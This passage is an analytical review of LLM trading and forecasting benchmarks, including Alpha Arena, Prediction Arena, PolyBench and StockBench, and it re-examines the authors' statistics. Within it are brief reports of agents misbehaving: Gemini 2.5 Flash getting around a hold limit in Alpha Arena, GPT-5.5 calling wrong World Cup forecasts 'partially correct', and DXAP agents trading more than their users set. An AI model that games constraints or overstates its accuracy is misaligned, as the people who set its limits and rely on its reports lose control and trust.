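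Qian, Peng and colleagues also conclude, without support from their table, that the agents consistently beat buying and holding. Only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset did so, and 16 of those were on BioMarin, the only one of the four assets that lost value. Tesla rose 46.9%, and none of the 20 agents matched it. The best, InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1, earned 40.8%. On ether, only HedgeFundAgent beat buying and holding.

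### AI-Trader

The two previous benchmarks select the news for the agent. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang et al., 2025) gives the agent only its holdings, current prices and a set of tools, and the agent must find everything else itself. The tools check prices, search the web, fetch financial news, do arithmetic and place trades. If an order costs more than the available cash, the harness rejects it and the agent must reconsider.

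Fan and colleagues describe the trading as live, with real economic consequences, but they name no broker or exchange account, and their tools limit prices and search results to the "current simulated time". The money was therefore probably simulated, and the same tools could also run a replay.

From October 1 to November 7, 2025, the agents could trade Nasdaq-100 stocks every hour and 50 large Shanghai stocks every day. They also traded ten cryptocurrencies daily from November 1 to 14.

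| Model | US stocks | Chinese stocks | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.6% | 1.3% | −14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.4% | −1.2% | −12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.1% | 0.8% | −15.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | −3.5% | −16.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.4% | −3.9% | −16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.1% | −1.5% | −18.6% |
| Market index | 1.9% | 1.7% | −14.3% |

Three agents beat the index in the US and none did in China. Fan and colleagues suggest that agents do better in markets with heavy trading and fewer policy shocks. But the agents traded hourly in the US and daily in China, so how often they traded could also explain the difference. The test lasted five weeks, which is too short to rule out luck.

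In cryptocurrencies, only DeepSeek-V3.1 beat the index. It held up to 41% of its account in cash while prices were falling, which is enough to lose less than the market even if its coins did no better than the index.

The harness can strongly affect a model's results, as it did on October 10, 2025, when President Trump threatened large tariffs on Chinese goods and the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. In AI-Trader, DeepSeek-V3.1 found the news and cut its technology stocks from about 99% of the account to 70%. It bought shares in PepsiCo and an electricity company and kept 17% in cash, which limited its loss. In LiveTradeBench, the same model was one of the worst performers that day. There it used the previous day's news and made one allocation a day, while the AI-Trader agent could search and trade every hour.

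Searching did not always help. Later that month, DeepSeek-V3.1 read a single article predicting a slow rise in Chinese shares and moved into energy and banking stocks without checking further. It then missed most of a strong rally on October 24.

### Alpha Arena

In Alpha Arena, the AI research lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade without human intervention on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max. The first season ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025.

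The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader can go long to profit from a rise or short to profit from a fall. Perpetual futures also allow leverage, which means holding a position several times larger than the money set aside for it. If losses use up most of that money, the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trading loop in which, every two to three minutes, the harness sent each model its account details, along with recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six coins. The model received no news and no record of its earlier reasoning. It could open a long or short position, hold it or close it. For each position, it chose the size and leverage, stated its confidence and gave an exit plan with a target price,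 a stop-loss price and a condition that would invalidate the plan.

One trade by Claude shows how leverage magnifies gains and losses. On October 19, with an account worth $10,259, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20-fold leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, or six and a half times the account. The next day, the price rose 2.8% to the target of $111,000, and the position closed with a gain of about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. A 3.8% fall from the purchase price would have led to liquidation. The harness prompted Claude about this position 443 times over almost 16 hours, and Claude kept to its plan each time.

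The trade also shows a cost that paper trading can miss. The prompt gave the price of bitcoin as $107,982.50, but the order filled $43.50 higher. The difference is only $27 on 0.62 bitcoin, but an agent that trades every few minutes would pay such amounts repeatedly.

Four of the six models lost money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025). Qwen3-Max came first with about $12,200, while Grok 4 ended with $4,208 and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. The order could easily have been different, since ForkLog reports that DeepSeek at one point had a profit of over $13,000, and Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang, wrote that Qwen3-Max pulled ahead only at the very end.

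The result also depended on position size. Qwen3-Max took the largest positions, often several times those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found no link between confidence and performance. Nof1's instructions tied position size to confidence, so Qwen3-Max's high reported confidence could have made its gains and losses larger without its forecasts being any better.

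Nof1 had written those instructions because, in trial runs, the agents traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. It then required exit plans, encouraged fewer and larger positions, and introduced leverage. The season therefore tested the models under rules that Nof1 had already adjusted in response to their behavior.

Small changes to the prompt also affected the models' behavior. When price lists ran from newest to oldest, several models read them in the wrong order despite explicit notes and mistook rises for falls. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models hesitate. In another trial, Nof1 allowed no more than three holds in a row, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the limit by issuing a command to set a new trading plan and then holding again.

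Nof1 warns against naming a best trading model from one short season, and its trial runs had produced different rankings. It is more confident in the trading patterns that recurred across runs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely took short positions, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took them much more often.

Nof1 changed most of the rules for season 1.5, which it launched on November 19, 2025. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reports that the agents now traded US stocks, with Kimi 2 and an unnamed model joining the six model families from the first season. Each model entered four competitions:

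| Competition | Rules |
|---|---|
| New Baseline | Access to news, a memory and the chance to learn from past results |
| Monk Mode | Emphasis on preserving capital |
| Situational Awareness | Each model can see its rank and the others' results |
| Max Leverage | Every trade must use high leverage |

The eight models had $320,000 in total, with $10,000 for each of 32 entries. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Sina's review of both seasons, reports that the models traded real money without human intervention.

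Four accounts per model provide more evidence than one, because a model that does well under all four sets of rules is less likely to have just been lucky. They are not repeat runs, however, since the rules differ and all four accounts trade through the same days. Leverage again spread the results quickly. When ForkLog reported the launch, Gemini 3 Pro's account in the Max Leverage competition had already risen to $11,743, while DeepSeek's had lost more than $1,000.

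### Two fleets of user-configured agents

The benchmarks above give every model the same instructions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which thousands of users configured agents that mostly ran on the same model. Barton and colleagues work at DX Research Group, which built both systems in the study.

The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, traded real money from February 26 to March 18, 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with a total of 4,984 ether. Every agent ran on Qwen3-235B-Thinking. About every five minutes, each agent chose whether to buy or sell one of 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet trends. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees.

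The second fleet, DXAP, traded perpetual futures at live Hyperliquid prices from June 8 to August 15, 2026. Most accounts had $10,000 in simulated money, and a few used real money. Around 100 agents were active at any time, nearly all of them running on Qwen3.7-Plus.

In both fleets, users set five sliders from 1 to 5 for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also write a strategy in their own words.

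#### What settings and prompts changed

In DXAP, each step up on the risk slider was associated with an increase of about 0.4 in leverage. An agent set to 1 might choose 4-fold leverage, and one set to 5 might choose 5.7-fold. If the user named a leverage in the written strategy, the agent usually kept close to it. Market conditions made almost no difference to leverage. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving. The median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices moved almost six times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. The median return fell from −0.1% in the calmest group to −1.0% in the most volatile.

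The harness also influenced which assets the agents bought. It showed them a list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. Agents bought the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not (95% interval 1.49 to 2.06). This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, because market conditions were much the same for both assets.

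The two fleets behaved differently when sliders and written strategies conflicted. In DX Terminal Pro, agents with the lowest activity setting traded more if the written strategy strongly called for trading, but the share of calls on which they traded rose only from 1.5% to 4%. In DXAP, agents often followed the written strategy over the slider and traded far more than their users had set.

In DX Terminal Pro, owners who wrote specific numerical instructions were 4.2 times as likely as typical owners to make a profit. Of the 87 owners who used only the controls, not the chat, 41% made a profit, compared with 16% of all accounts. These owners may have differed in other ways, such as experience or how much they traded, so the figures don't prove that the instructions caused the profits.

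Asking the agents to think about risk had little effect. DXAP agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes as when they did not. Exchange-style orders would have worked better. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, mostly by avoiding liquidations, but the positions would still have lost money overall.

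Memory could also do harm. One agent made 31 of its 32 trades under a strategy that the user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

Running so many copies of one model also created a problem that a test with a few small accounts would not reveal. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active DX Terminal Pro agents bought the same coin within an hour. Tests usually assume that an agent's orders are too small to affect prices, but that is unlikely to hold when almost half the agents are buying at once.

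#### Why Barton and colleagues claim no edge

Neither fleet made money for its typical user. The median DX Terminal Pro account ended with about half its starting value. From June 8 to July 26, 2026, the DXAP agents together lost $217,000, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees. The simulated accounts filled every order at the current price and ignored funding, the regular payments between holders of perpetual futures, so real results would probably have been worse.

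Barton and colleagues also compared the DXAP agents with human traders on Hyperliquid. Over four days ending August 15, 41% of the agents' completed trades made a profit, compared with 50% for the humans. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the human accounts were profitable. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out some of the worst traders, but the agents lost money regardless of that comparison.

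Barton and colleagues also could not find a reliable group of winners among the agents. They divided the agents by eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine groups of users. No group had a return clearly above zero after they accounted for trades on the same day being exposed to the same market. Agents that did well in one period were no more likely to do well in the next. Barton and colleagues had earlier identified two groups as the only profitable ones, but withdrew both claims when they found that the apparent differences came from the groups being active on different days.

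To check whether a different model might have done better, they also replayed 416 situations from the fleet with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models in June 2026. The three models' decisions were equally good within the margin of error, although the test cost $204 with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with Qwen3.7-Plus. The replay covers only seven days and short-term trades, so it doesn't rule out a difference over longer periods.

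Chance produced large differences even between identical agents. Agents with the same prompt template ended about $3,500 apart, and shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21.

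## Live trading in prediction markets

A test with event contracts can wait for the contracts to pay out, whereas a stock test has to value the agent's holdings at the last day's prices. The payout rules are published in advance and usually name a source for the outcome.

However, somebody has to decide how the rules apply. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a contract on whether Iran's leader Khamenei would be out of power. The outcome could depend on whether something had prevented him from fulfilling his duties, which might include getting stuck in an elevator and missing a key meeting. On Kalshi, a staff member decides such cases. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA stake their coins and vote, and those on the losing side forfeit coins. An agent can judge the event correctly and still lose money if it misjudges the ruling.

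### Prediction Arena on Kalshi

Prediction Arena, the real-money test by Zhang and colleagues, ran on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Six agents with $10,000 each acted every 15 to 45 minutes. The 15% limit per market applied, and open positions were valued at the bid price.

The agents could trade only in 29 recurring series of contracts, on subjects such as share indexes, inflation, bitcoin, daily temperatures, the Oscars and the Super Bowl. The prompt described two ways to make money: holding a contract until it settles, or selling after the price moves. To sell on Kalshi, an agent buys the opposite side, and the exchange pays $1 for each matched pair. If an agent buys Yes at 40 cents and later buys No at 50 cents, it has paid 90 cents for a pair worth $1 and gains 10 cents before fees.

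All six agents lost money. The middle column of returns in the table shows the change from each account's value on February 14, calculated from the published returns and final account values.

| Model | Jan 12 to Feb 14 | Feb 15 to Mar 9 | Whole run | Trades | Settled positions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
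| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

The final ranking resembles the ranking on February 14, with GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.20 swapping the top two places, but it includes the losses from the first phase. In the second phase alone, the order almost reversed. The two worst models of the first phase lost the least, and Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most. The weaker models may have traded less by then, since Zhang and colleagues mention that the decision to keep trading or stop affected second-phase results.

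In an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi, Grok 4.20 gained 10.9% on 112 trades. Zhang and colleagues present this result as the ideal combination of accuracy and large wins. It then lost 20% in the main run, so the earlier profit may have been luck.

### What explains the losses

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how accurate their first predictions were and how well they sized their positions, and they rule out market luck. Higher-ranked models generally won a larger share of their settled positions, but GLM-4.7 finished first despite winning less than a third. It held fewer than a fifth of its positions to settlement, so its win rate leaves out most of its trading. With only six models, each run once, the pattern could also be due to chance.

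Most of the evidence on accuracy concerns the weather. Only five of the 29 series were about weather, but temperature contracts settle daily, and they made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Kalshi run was largely a test of weather forecasting. It gave models little chance to show skill at predicting elections or inflation.

The agents also closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and for most models these early exits lost money on average. The agents paid the spread and a second fee on each one. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about $3 per trade over 886 trades, while Grok 4.1 Fast lost about $24 per trade over 129.

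Zhang and colleagues did not run a trader that picked contracts at random under the same rules, which would have helped separate trading costs from losses caused by bad forecasts. In Prediction Arena, the model makes the forecast and sets the size of the stake, so a poor return could come from either. In Raven-Agent, the system by Wang and colleagues, fixed code sets the stake.

### Fixed lists and free choice

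From February 9 to March 9, 2026, the same six models also had real money to trade on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange by keyword, category, trading volume or time to expiry.

| Model | Return on Polymarket | Trades | Settled positions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00% | 0 | – |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.09% | 95 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.42% | 127 | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.81% | 155 | 14.3% |
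| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | −1.85% | 18 | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −2.68% | 86 | 33.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report average returns of −1.1% on Polymarket and −22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but their tables don't support the Kalshi figure. It equals the average return of five of the six models on Kalshi over the full 57 days. That average excludes the sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, while the Polymarket average includes its return of zero.

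The tables give no account values for February 9. The closest available period is February 15 to March 9, when the six Kalshi accounts lost about 11% on average. The loss for the full four weeks was probably somewhat larger, because Grok 4.20 lost 9% on the afternoon of February 11. The agents still did much worse on Kalshi, but the gap is probably smaller than the published one.

The models may have lost less on Polymarket because they could choose their markets, if they are good at finding contracts with favorable prices. A simpler explanation is that they put less money at risk. They made about 17 trades a day on Polymarket, compared with about 51 on Kalshi. An agent that keeps 95% of its account in cash and loses a fifth of the rest has a return of −1%. The return on money staked would show whether the Polymarket trades were better.

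The agents' setup also differed between the two exchanges. On Polymarket, they had a larger memory for beliefs and plans, could buy fractions of a contract, and used search tools that filtered out markets with little trading. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate the effects of better market selection and more favorable prices. Letting the agents choose their markets on Kalshi, or giving them a fixed list on Polymarket, would isolate the effect of choice.

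When every agent is given the same fixed list of contracts, differences in return better reflect forecasting and trading ability. Letting agents choose their own contracts is closer to how people would use such agents, but two agents may then trade entirely different contracts, and one may do better because it found easier ones.

Zhang and colleagues highlight Grok 4.20's win rate of 71.4% on Polymarket, the highest in the study. Grok made only 18 trades, so it must have won either 5 of 7 settled positions or 10 of 14. Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well 23% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second.

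A win rate also ignores the price paid. If each winning contract pays $1, an agent that buys seven contracts at 80 cents and wins five loses 60 cents. An agent that buys 19 contracts at 8 cents and wins two makes 48 cents, with a win rate of 10.5%. GLM-4.7 had the same win rate and almost broke even, while Grok 4.20 won far more often and lost more.

### Three days with newer models

Four newer models joined Prediction Arena on March 6, 2026, and traded with simulated money until March 9. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.11% on 46, and GLM-5 lost 4.09% on 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi but gained 6.02% on Polymarket, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%.

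These results don't show that newer models trade better. Three days is too short to tell, and paper trading had an advantage. Its simulated orders always filled, whereas the exchange often rejected the real-money agents' orders because nobody was offering contracts at their price. Zhang and colleagues make both points, yet they also present Gemini's 6%, which could just as well be luck, as evidence that the platform strongly affects which models succeed.

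### PolyBench

In Prediction Arena, each model trades one account in a single run. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) instead collected many separate decisions. From February 6 to 12, 2026, it recorded 38,666 Polymarket contracts on 4,997 events, with news for most of them and order books for about half. Of these contracts, 5,097 had an order book, news and an outcome by the time of scoring.

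In PolyBench, seven models each saw a contract's rules, prices and news as of the recorded time. They could skip the contract, or name a side to buy and state their confidence from 0 to 1. The harness ignored any choice with a confidence below 0.6. The models probably made their choices after the outcomes, since Cheng and colleagues report the cost of running them on contracts that had already settled. If so, PolyBench is a replay of recorded evidence, and its protection from contamination depends on the models' training cutoffs.

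The harness multiplies the confidence by a base stake, normally $10, and spends the result on the recorded offers, starting with the cheapest. The main score is the confidence-weighted return:

Confidence-weighted return = total profit / total money invested

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.9 in a contract priced at 60 cents and 0.7 in another at 35 cents. It bets in proportion to its confidence, spending $9 on 15 of the first contract and $7 on 20 of the second. If the first pays out and the second doesn't, the model gains $6 and loses $7, a net loss of $1 on $16, or a return of −6.25%. With $10 on each, the return would have been −16.7%. Weighting by confidence helps when the model is more confident in the contracts that pay out.

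| Model | Correct choices | Return with equal stakes | Confidence-weighted return | Sharpe ratio per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 11.1% | 17.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 0.01 |
| Trinity-Large | 42.7% | −12.4% | −9.2% | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −15.3% | −11.4% | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −15.9% | −12.1% | −0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −19.4% | −17.8% | −0.22 |
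| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −26.1% | −25.2% | −0.22 |

Every model did better with the weighting, and Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are more confident when they are more likely to be right. But the stake does not depend on the contract's price. A model with a confidence of 0.9 in a contract priced at 95 cents should not buy it, yet it stakes more on that contract than on one priced at 40 cents in which it has a confidence of 0.7.

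The two profits are weak evidence of skill. A few long shots that returned over 1,000% produced the largest jumps in the models' results. If trades are independent, a Sharpe ratio of 0.02 per trade over about 5,000 trades puts the average return only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. Gemini 3 Flash's average return is about 0.7 standard errors above zero. By the same calculation, the losses of Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 are far too large to be chance. But trades on related contracts are not independent, which makes all these figures less certain.

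The profits also depended on small stakes. As Cheng and colleagues raised the base stake from $10 toward $1,000, the models used up the best offers and had to pay more. Gemini 3 Flash's return shrank, and MiMo-V2-Flash's return held up only to a base stake of about $500.

The sample may have been biased because it included only contracts that had settled by the time of scoring. The last recorded settlement was on February 21. A contract on whether an event will happen by the end of March can normally settle that early only if the event happens. If the sample contained many such contracts, it would have favored models that bet on unlikely events happening.

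PolyBench tests little of what an agent must do over time. A model gets each contract once and holds its position to settlement. It never revises a forecast, sells a position or runs short of money. A loss on one contract doesn't reduce what it can stake on the next, so the order of the contracts doesn't affect the score. The data also cover only one week, so a single move in bitcoin could decide many of the cryptocurrency contracts, on which the models did especially badly.

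### Prophet Arena

In Prophet Arena, the model only forecasts, and a fixed rule places the bets. For *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) collected Kalshi events while they were open and used GPT-4o to search for news. They gave every model the same news and market prices and asked for a probability for each contract. Their results cover 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports.

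The rule then stakes $1 on every contract, where p is the model's probability of Yes:

Buy Yes if p / price of Yes ≥ (1 − p) / price of No. Otherwise, buy No.

Suppose Yes costs 52 cents, No costs 50 cents, and the model's probability for Yes is 55%. The ratio of probability to price is 1.06 for Yes and 0.90 for No, so the rule buys Yes. One dollar buys 1.92 contracts, which pay $1.92 or nothing. The model's score is its average payout per dollar, and a score of 1 means breaking even. If the model's probability is 51%, both ratios are about 0.98. The rule still places a bet, although a sensible trader would not, and the expected loss by the model's own estimate is about 2 cents per dollar.

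| Forecaster | Brier score | Average payout per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.943 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.883 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.864 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.899 |

These are five of the 23 models tested. Yang and colleagues call the returns promising, but even GPT-5, whose forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, lost 5.7 cents per dollar. Grok-4 had the second-best Brier score but only the fourth-best payout. A $1 bet buys 50 contracts at 2 cents but barely more than one at 90 cents, so a few low-priced contracts can determine most of the payout while hardly affecting the Brier score.

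The market's payout of 0.899 is a weak benchmark. When the forecast is the market's own probability, the two ratios in the rule are equal, and the rule as stated always buys Yes. Events have an average of 53 contracts, so many of these purchases are long shots, which tend to lose money on Kalshi. GPT-5 therefore beat a strategy of buying Yes on every contract, including the long shots, which is much easier than beating the market.

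The comparison also depended on timing. Several models were more accurate than the market long before resolution, but as the event approached, market prices reflected news faster and became more accurate than the models. A test with mostly long-dated contracts could make the same models look better than a test with daily contracts. Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts from the last three hours, when the latest news matters more than reasoning.

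### The 2026 World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in Expert Mode on all 104 matches, from June 11 to July 19, 2026. About 24 hours before each match, each agent searched the web, gave probabilities for a win by either team or a draw, and could bet up to $100 of simulated money at a bookmaker's odds. After the match, it received the score and reviewed its forecast.

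A bookmaker's odds imply probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin, which averaged 5% in this study. If the odds imply 63%, 23.1% and 18.9%, dividing each by 1.05 gives 60%, 22% and 18%. Ding and colleagues scored these adjusted probabilities as a fifth forecaster but settled bets at the original odds. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors on all three outcomes, so a forecast of one third for each outcome would score 0.667.

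| Forecaster | Brier score | Bets | Money staked | Profit | Return | Bets against the favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.471 | 104 | $6,305 | $650 | 10.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 55 | $1,471 | $118 | 8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 103 | $8,660 | $322 | 3.7% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| Bookmaker | 0.469 | – | – | – | – | – |
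| $100 on every favorite | – | 104 | $10,400 | $1,041 | 10.0% | 0% |

The four agents made nearly identical forecasts. They all named the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the bookmaker's. Their returns differed because they bet differently. Claude cited the odds in every forecast but bet mostly on draws and underdogs, and it tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok nearly always backed the favorite and staked more when it was more confident.

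In Ding and colleagues' table, Grok gained 33% on about five bets against the favorite, while the other three agents lost between 12% and 24% on such bets. Their text states instead that every agent lost money on them. Favorites also did unusually well in this tournament. Those with an implied probability of about 62% won 78% of the time. Claude's bets might have looked better in a tournament with more upsets.

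Betting $100 on every favorite earned more than any agent did, but even this profit could be luck. At typical odds for favorites, chance alone moves the return on 104 equal bets by about 7 percentage points. It moves the return on Claude's bets, which were fewer and at longer odds, by roughly 14 points.

Timing may also have helped the agents. Ding and colleagues mostly used the odds from when betting opened, while the agents could read news up to the day before the match. An agent could therefore profit from news of an injury even if the bookmaker had already adjusted its odds by the time of the forecast. *WorldCupArena* (2026), another test on the same tournament, uses the last Polymarket price in the 24 hours before kickoff, which is a harder comparison.

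Bets in the World Cup test settled on the score after 90 minutes, so a team that won on penalties counted as having drawn. All four agents were wrong on eight matches, and in four of those matches the favorite drew before a penalty shootout.

The agents differed in how often they acknowledged their mistakes. When its top choice was wrong, Gemini called its forecast incorrect in 86% of cases, but GPT-5.5 did so in only 36%, often choosing "partially correct" instead. An agent that keeps such reviews in its memory could base later bets on a record that overstates its accuracy.

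### Related bets and the true sample size

These tests include hundreds or thousands of bets, but many of the bets depend on the same facts. Grok 4.20's Kalshi account peaked at $11,555 on February 6, 2026, after 17 days of correct predictions. On the afternoon of February 11, several related positions settled against it within hours, and the account fell from $10,196 to $9,279. The 15% limit applied to each market separately, so it could not prevent this loss.

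Related bets also make a sample look larger than it is. If bets come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, then n bets carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

Effective number of bets = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The six Kalshi agents had about 117 settled positions each. If these came in groups of ten, such as temperature contracts affected by the same weather, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 32 independent bets.

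Prophet Arena's 72,136 contracts come from 1,367 events, so the number of events is a better guide to its sample size. The gap is larger in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, which simulates a $1 bet on Polymarket every hour for each economic indicator. A week of betting on one inflation figure produces 168 bets that are all settled by that figure. Adding models doesn't make up for having few events. The World Cup test has 416 forecasts, but its four agents mostly made the same ones.

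In their September 2026 replay of newer models, Tao and colleagues reduced the problem by limiting each event to one contract and calculating uncertainty over questions instead of trades. The resulting 95% intervals are wide, ranging from a loss of 28.7 cents per dollar to a gain of 19.1 cents for GPT-5.6 Terra's 231 trades held to settlement, and from a loss of 23.7 cents to a gain of 18.8 cents for Claude Sonnet 5's 278 trades.

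## Replaying stock markets

A tester who replays old market data has to keep the agent from knowing what happened afterwards. The benchmark StockBench does this by using only recent months. A later benchmark, rta-bench-1, goes back as far as 2020, so it needs other protections.

### StockBench

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replays the 82 trading days from March 3 to June 30, 2025, a period chosen because it fell after the knowledge cutoffs of the main models then in use. Each agent starts with $100,000 and can trade the 20 stocks with the highest weights in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies. The stocks, listed on the project page, include Apple, JPMorgan Chase, Boeing and McDonald's.

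Each trading day has four steps. The agent first sees the opening price of every stock, its own holdings and recent trades, and up to five news articles per stock from the previous 48 hours. It then picks stocks to study more closely and receives company data on them, such as market value and dividend yield. Next, it decides whether to increase, reduce or keep each holding. Finally, the harness converts the decisions into shares at the opening price and prompts the agent to revise any orders that exceed its available cash. The agent therefore trades at a price it has already seen, and it pays no trading costs.

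The baseline splits the money equally among the 20 stocks on the first day and holds them. The table gives averages over three runs of each model.

| Model | Return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.3% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.1% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% |
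| o3 | 1.9% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Buy and hold | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.2% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | 14.4% |

Eight of the 13 agents earned more than the buy-and-hold baseline and all 13 had a smaller drawdown, although Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most agents struggle to beat it. The leads are small and would be smaller after costs. The seven best models are within 0.6 percentage points of each other, while the standard deviation across repeated runs was about 0.3 points for GLM-4.5, 1.4 for Kimi K2 and 1.8 for o3. Three runs per model are too few to rank these seven.

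The result also depended on the period. Every agent did worse than the baseline in a falling market from January to April 2025 and better in a rising one from May to August. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. Agents would produce this pattern without any skill if they favored stocks with larger swings than average. That explanation fits poorly with their smaller drawdowns in the main test, but returns alone are not enough to rule it out or confirm it.

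Returns also varied with the list of stocks the agents could trade. With a list of five stocks, Kimi K2 lost 4.6% and GPT-OSS-120B lost 5.7%. With ten stocks, they gained 3.2% and 2.5%, and with 30 they lost 0.5% and 0.9%. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents find larger portfolios harder to manage. But the two models' returns rose and fell together, so much of the difference probably comes from which stocks were on the list.

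Chen and colleagues planned to keep moving the test period forward, but their March 2026 revision still reports the same four months. Those months are not a fair test of newer models such as GPT-5.5, whose training data may cover them.

### When a headline becomes public

Wang published the replay rta-bench-1 in November 2026. It covers three periods of about a year each: a long decline in 2022, the crash and rebound of 2020, and a mostly rising market from January 2 to November 11, 2026. The replay includes news, so the harness needs the time each headline appeared.

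The New York exchanges close at 4 p.m., and many companies publish their results shortly afterwards. Suppose a stock closes at $100, the company reports strong earnings at 4:05 p.m., and the stock opens at $104 the next morning and closes at $103.90. A backtest that matches news to prices by calendar date pairs the earnings news with the $100 close, so a rule that buys on good news appears to earn 3.9%. A trader who bought at the next open would have paid $104 and lost about 0.1% by the close.

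Wang measured this effect by applying a simple trading rule to the 2026 data. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against the stock after a miss or a lowered outlook. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| How news meets prices | Trades | Average per trade | Average for headlines published after the close |
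|---|---|---|---|
| By calendar date, traded from close to close | 444 | 32.0 basis points | 103.0 basis points |
| By publication time, traded from the next open | 458 | −6.7 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

Of the headlines, 178 were published after the close. If each led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the first row lost about 15 basis points each, so the rule's entire profit came from trades at assumed prices from before the news was published.

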